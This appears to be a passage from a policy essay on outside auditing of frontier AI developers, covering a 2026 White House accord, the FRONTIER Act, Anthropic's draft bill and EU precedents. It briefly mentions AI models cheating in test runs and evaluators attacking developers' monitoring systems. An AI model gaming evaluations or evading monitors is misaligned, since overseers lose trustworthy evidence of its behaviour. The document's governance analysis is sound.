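On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a monitoring program runs properly without seeing any evaluation records.

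The Accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the companies agreed only to meet regularly and set standards, and no signatory gains access to a competitor's results. US consumer law can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but a federal or state agency would have to bring the case.

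### Bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It sets out two kinds of outside check.

| | Annual audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
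| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |

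The ongoing assessment would close two gaps in the Illinois law. The verifier could find a framework too weak, so a company could not guarantee itself a clean report by writing a vague one. Commerce would also get the verifier's findings directly, and officials could ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could read its private report and then withdraw without a public announcement.

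Developers would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access. Developers could redact the published version on listed grounds, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, Commerce would have 30 days to review it and could read the unredacted version in private. This review resembles the neutral appeal that voluntary agreements lack, but the verifier would have no right to start it.

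A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. Commerce would have to decide, for instance, whether the free computing that METR accepts from developers compromises its independence. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers would compete on their track records and that the threat of losing a licence would deter biased or shoddy work. The argument about competition is weaker, because developers choose and pay the verifiers and may well prefer a lenient one.

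Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, Politico reported on October 16. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the outcome. Evaluators that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours, but only a federal judge could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

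Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would let officials act only if a model might seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The proposals differ more over who can stop a model, since the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a halt without asking a judge first.

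Either proposal could affect the Illinois audits before they start. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would override state rules on third-party audits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also override them. On November 19, Trahan's office published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was not out by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

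Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting another bill, on AI testing and auditing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has worked with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz to draft one on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

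### Who could compare several developers

None of these laws, bills or pledges gives an outside auditor the right to compare several developers' results, but regulators are much closer to having that power. Under Article 91, the Commission could send the same questions to every developer with a systemic-risk model in the same week, as long as it needs the answers to check compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would receive the verifiers' reports on all the largest developers. It could also order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a finding, which would let it have the same test repeated at each company.

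The US government has access to several developers' models through voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. Little of this testing becomes public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how the center compares the models.

A private auditor could see several developers' records if each of them hired it. The FRONTIER Act's assessment rules do not prevent this, and a shortage of auditing firms would make it likely. With five very large developers and three licensed verifiers, at least one verifier would have to serve two or more developers. It would still write a separate report on each client, and confidentiality terms could stop it from using one client's figures in another's report.

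The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, shows how a legislator could go further. It requires annual independent audits of the largest platforms, a precedent that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) mentions. The Act also lets vetted researchers apply for internal data through a national regulator, and the same researcher can apply for data from several platforms. A platform concerned about its trade secrets can ask the regulator to change the request but can't simply refuse. An equivalent rule for AI would let an evaluator ask each developer how many of its test runs involved cheating, using the same definition of cheating for all of them.

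### What a legal duty would change for the other mechanisms

Legal compulsion would help federated queries most. If the law required all four developers in the earlier example to answer the same query from a regulator, developer C, which had the worst cheating rate, could not improve the industry's average by dropping out. An outsider also could not calculate C's rate by comparing answers with and without it.

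A developer legally required to reply could still reply dishonestly, so the regulator would still want evidence that the right program ran on the full file. A fine for incomplete information deters omissions only if someone can discover them. Requiring developers to submit digital fingerprints of their records as they create them would make later changes detectable, but none of the three state laws is known to include such a rule. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for five years, which would preserve evidence but not show that it is unaltered. Commerce could require fingerprints through its power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

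The FRONTIER Act could also make reporting formats more uniform. It would require developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their model reports, and Commerce could prescribe the layout. The reports would have to cover each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer conducted under its framework, and its result. That comes close to a legal duty of completeness, although a good-faith mistake would not count as a violation. If Commerce required developers to report the number of attempts, the grader and any excluded items, as the best voluntary formats do, readers could see which scores are comparable.

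### For and against compulsion

Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Under voluntary schemes, developers with the most to hide have the most reason not to take part, and those that admit evaluators take on extra legal risk. Requiring audits of every developer would end that imbalance, which may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law.

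Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.005% of a year's sales for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Some executives would pay that to avoid publishing a bad finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a refusal that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

One practical objection is that there are not enough auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Money is a smaller problem, since the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company required to hire an auditor under the law. But METR already struggles to hire enough qualified researchers, and a legal deadline could push developers towards firms that know how to audit paperwork but not how to judge a hacking test.

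Industry groups object to having many different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers every kind of AI law, so it is of little use for judging the cost of an audit. The objection is also weaker for the three state frontier laws, because they closely resemble one another.

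Giving results to a government carries a different risk, since a developer might fear that officials would use them against it in a dispute. CNA reported that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that in June Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An independent verifier that reads the records and sends the government only its findings would reduce this risk, but under the FRONTIER Act officials could also ask for the supporting evidence.

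Requiring access by law could also make it shallower. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators attack their monitoring systems from the inside, which no state law requires. A company that must admit an auditor may have its lawyers handle the audit and supply only what the statute lists. A legal duty would therefore probably work best if it were limited to a complete list of tests for each dangerous capability, a ban on quiet withdrawal, and access for officials to unredacted findings. Developers and evaluators could still agree on deeper work. Illinois has until 2028 to learn from the outside auditors that the Accord's signatories have promised to use, provided the companies disclose what those auditors did.
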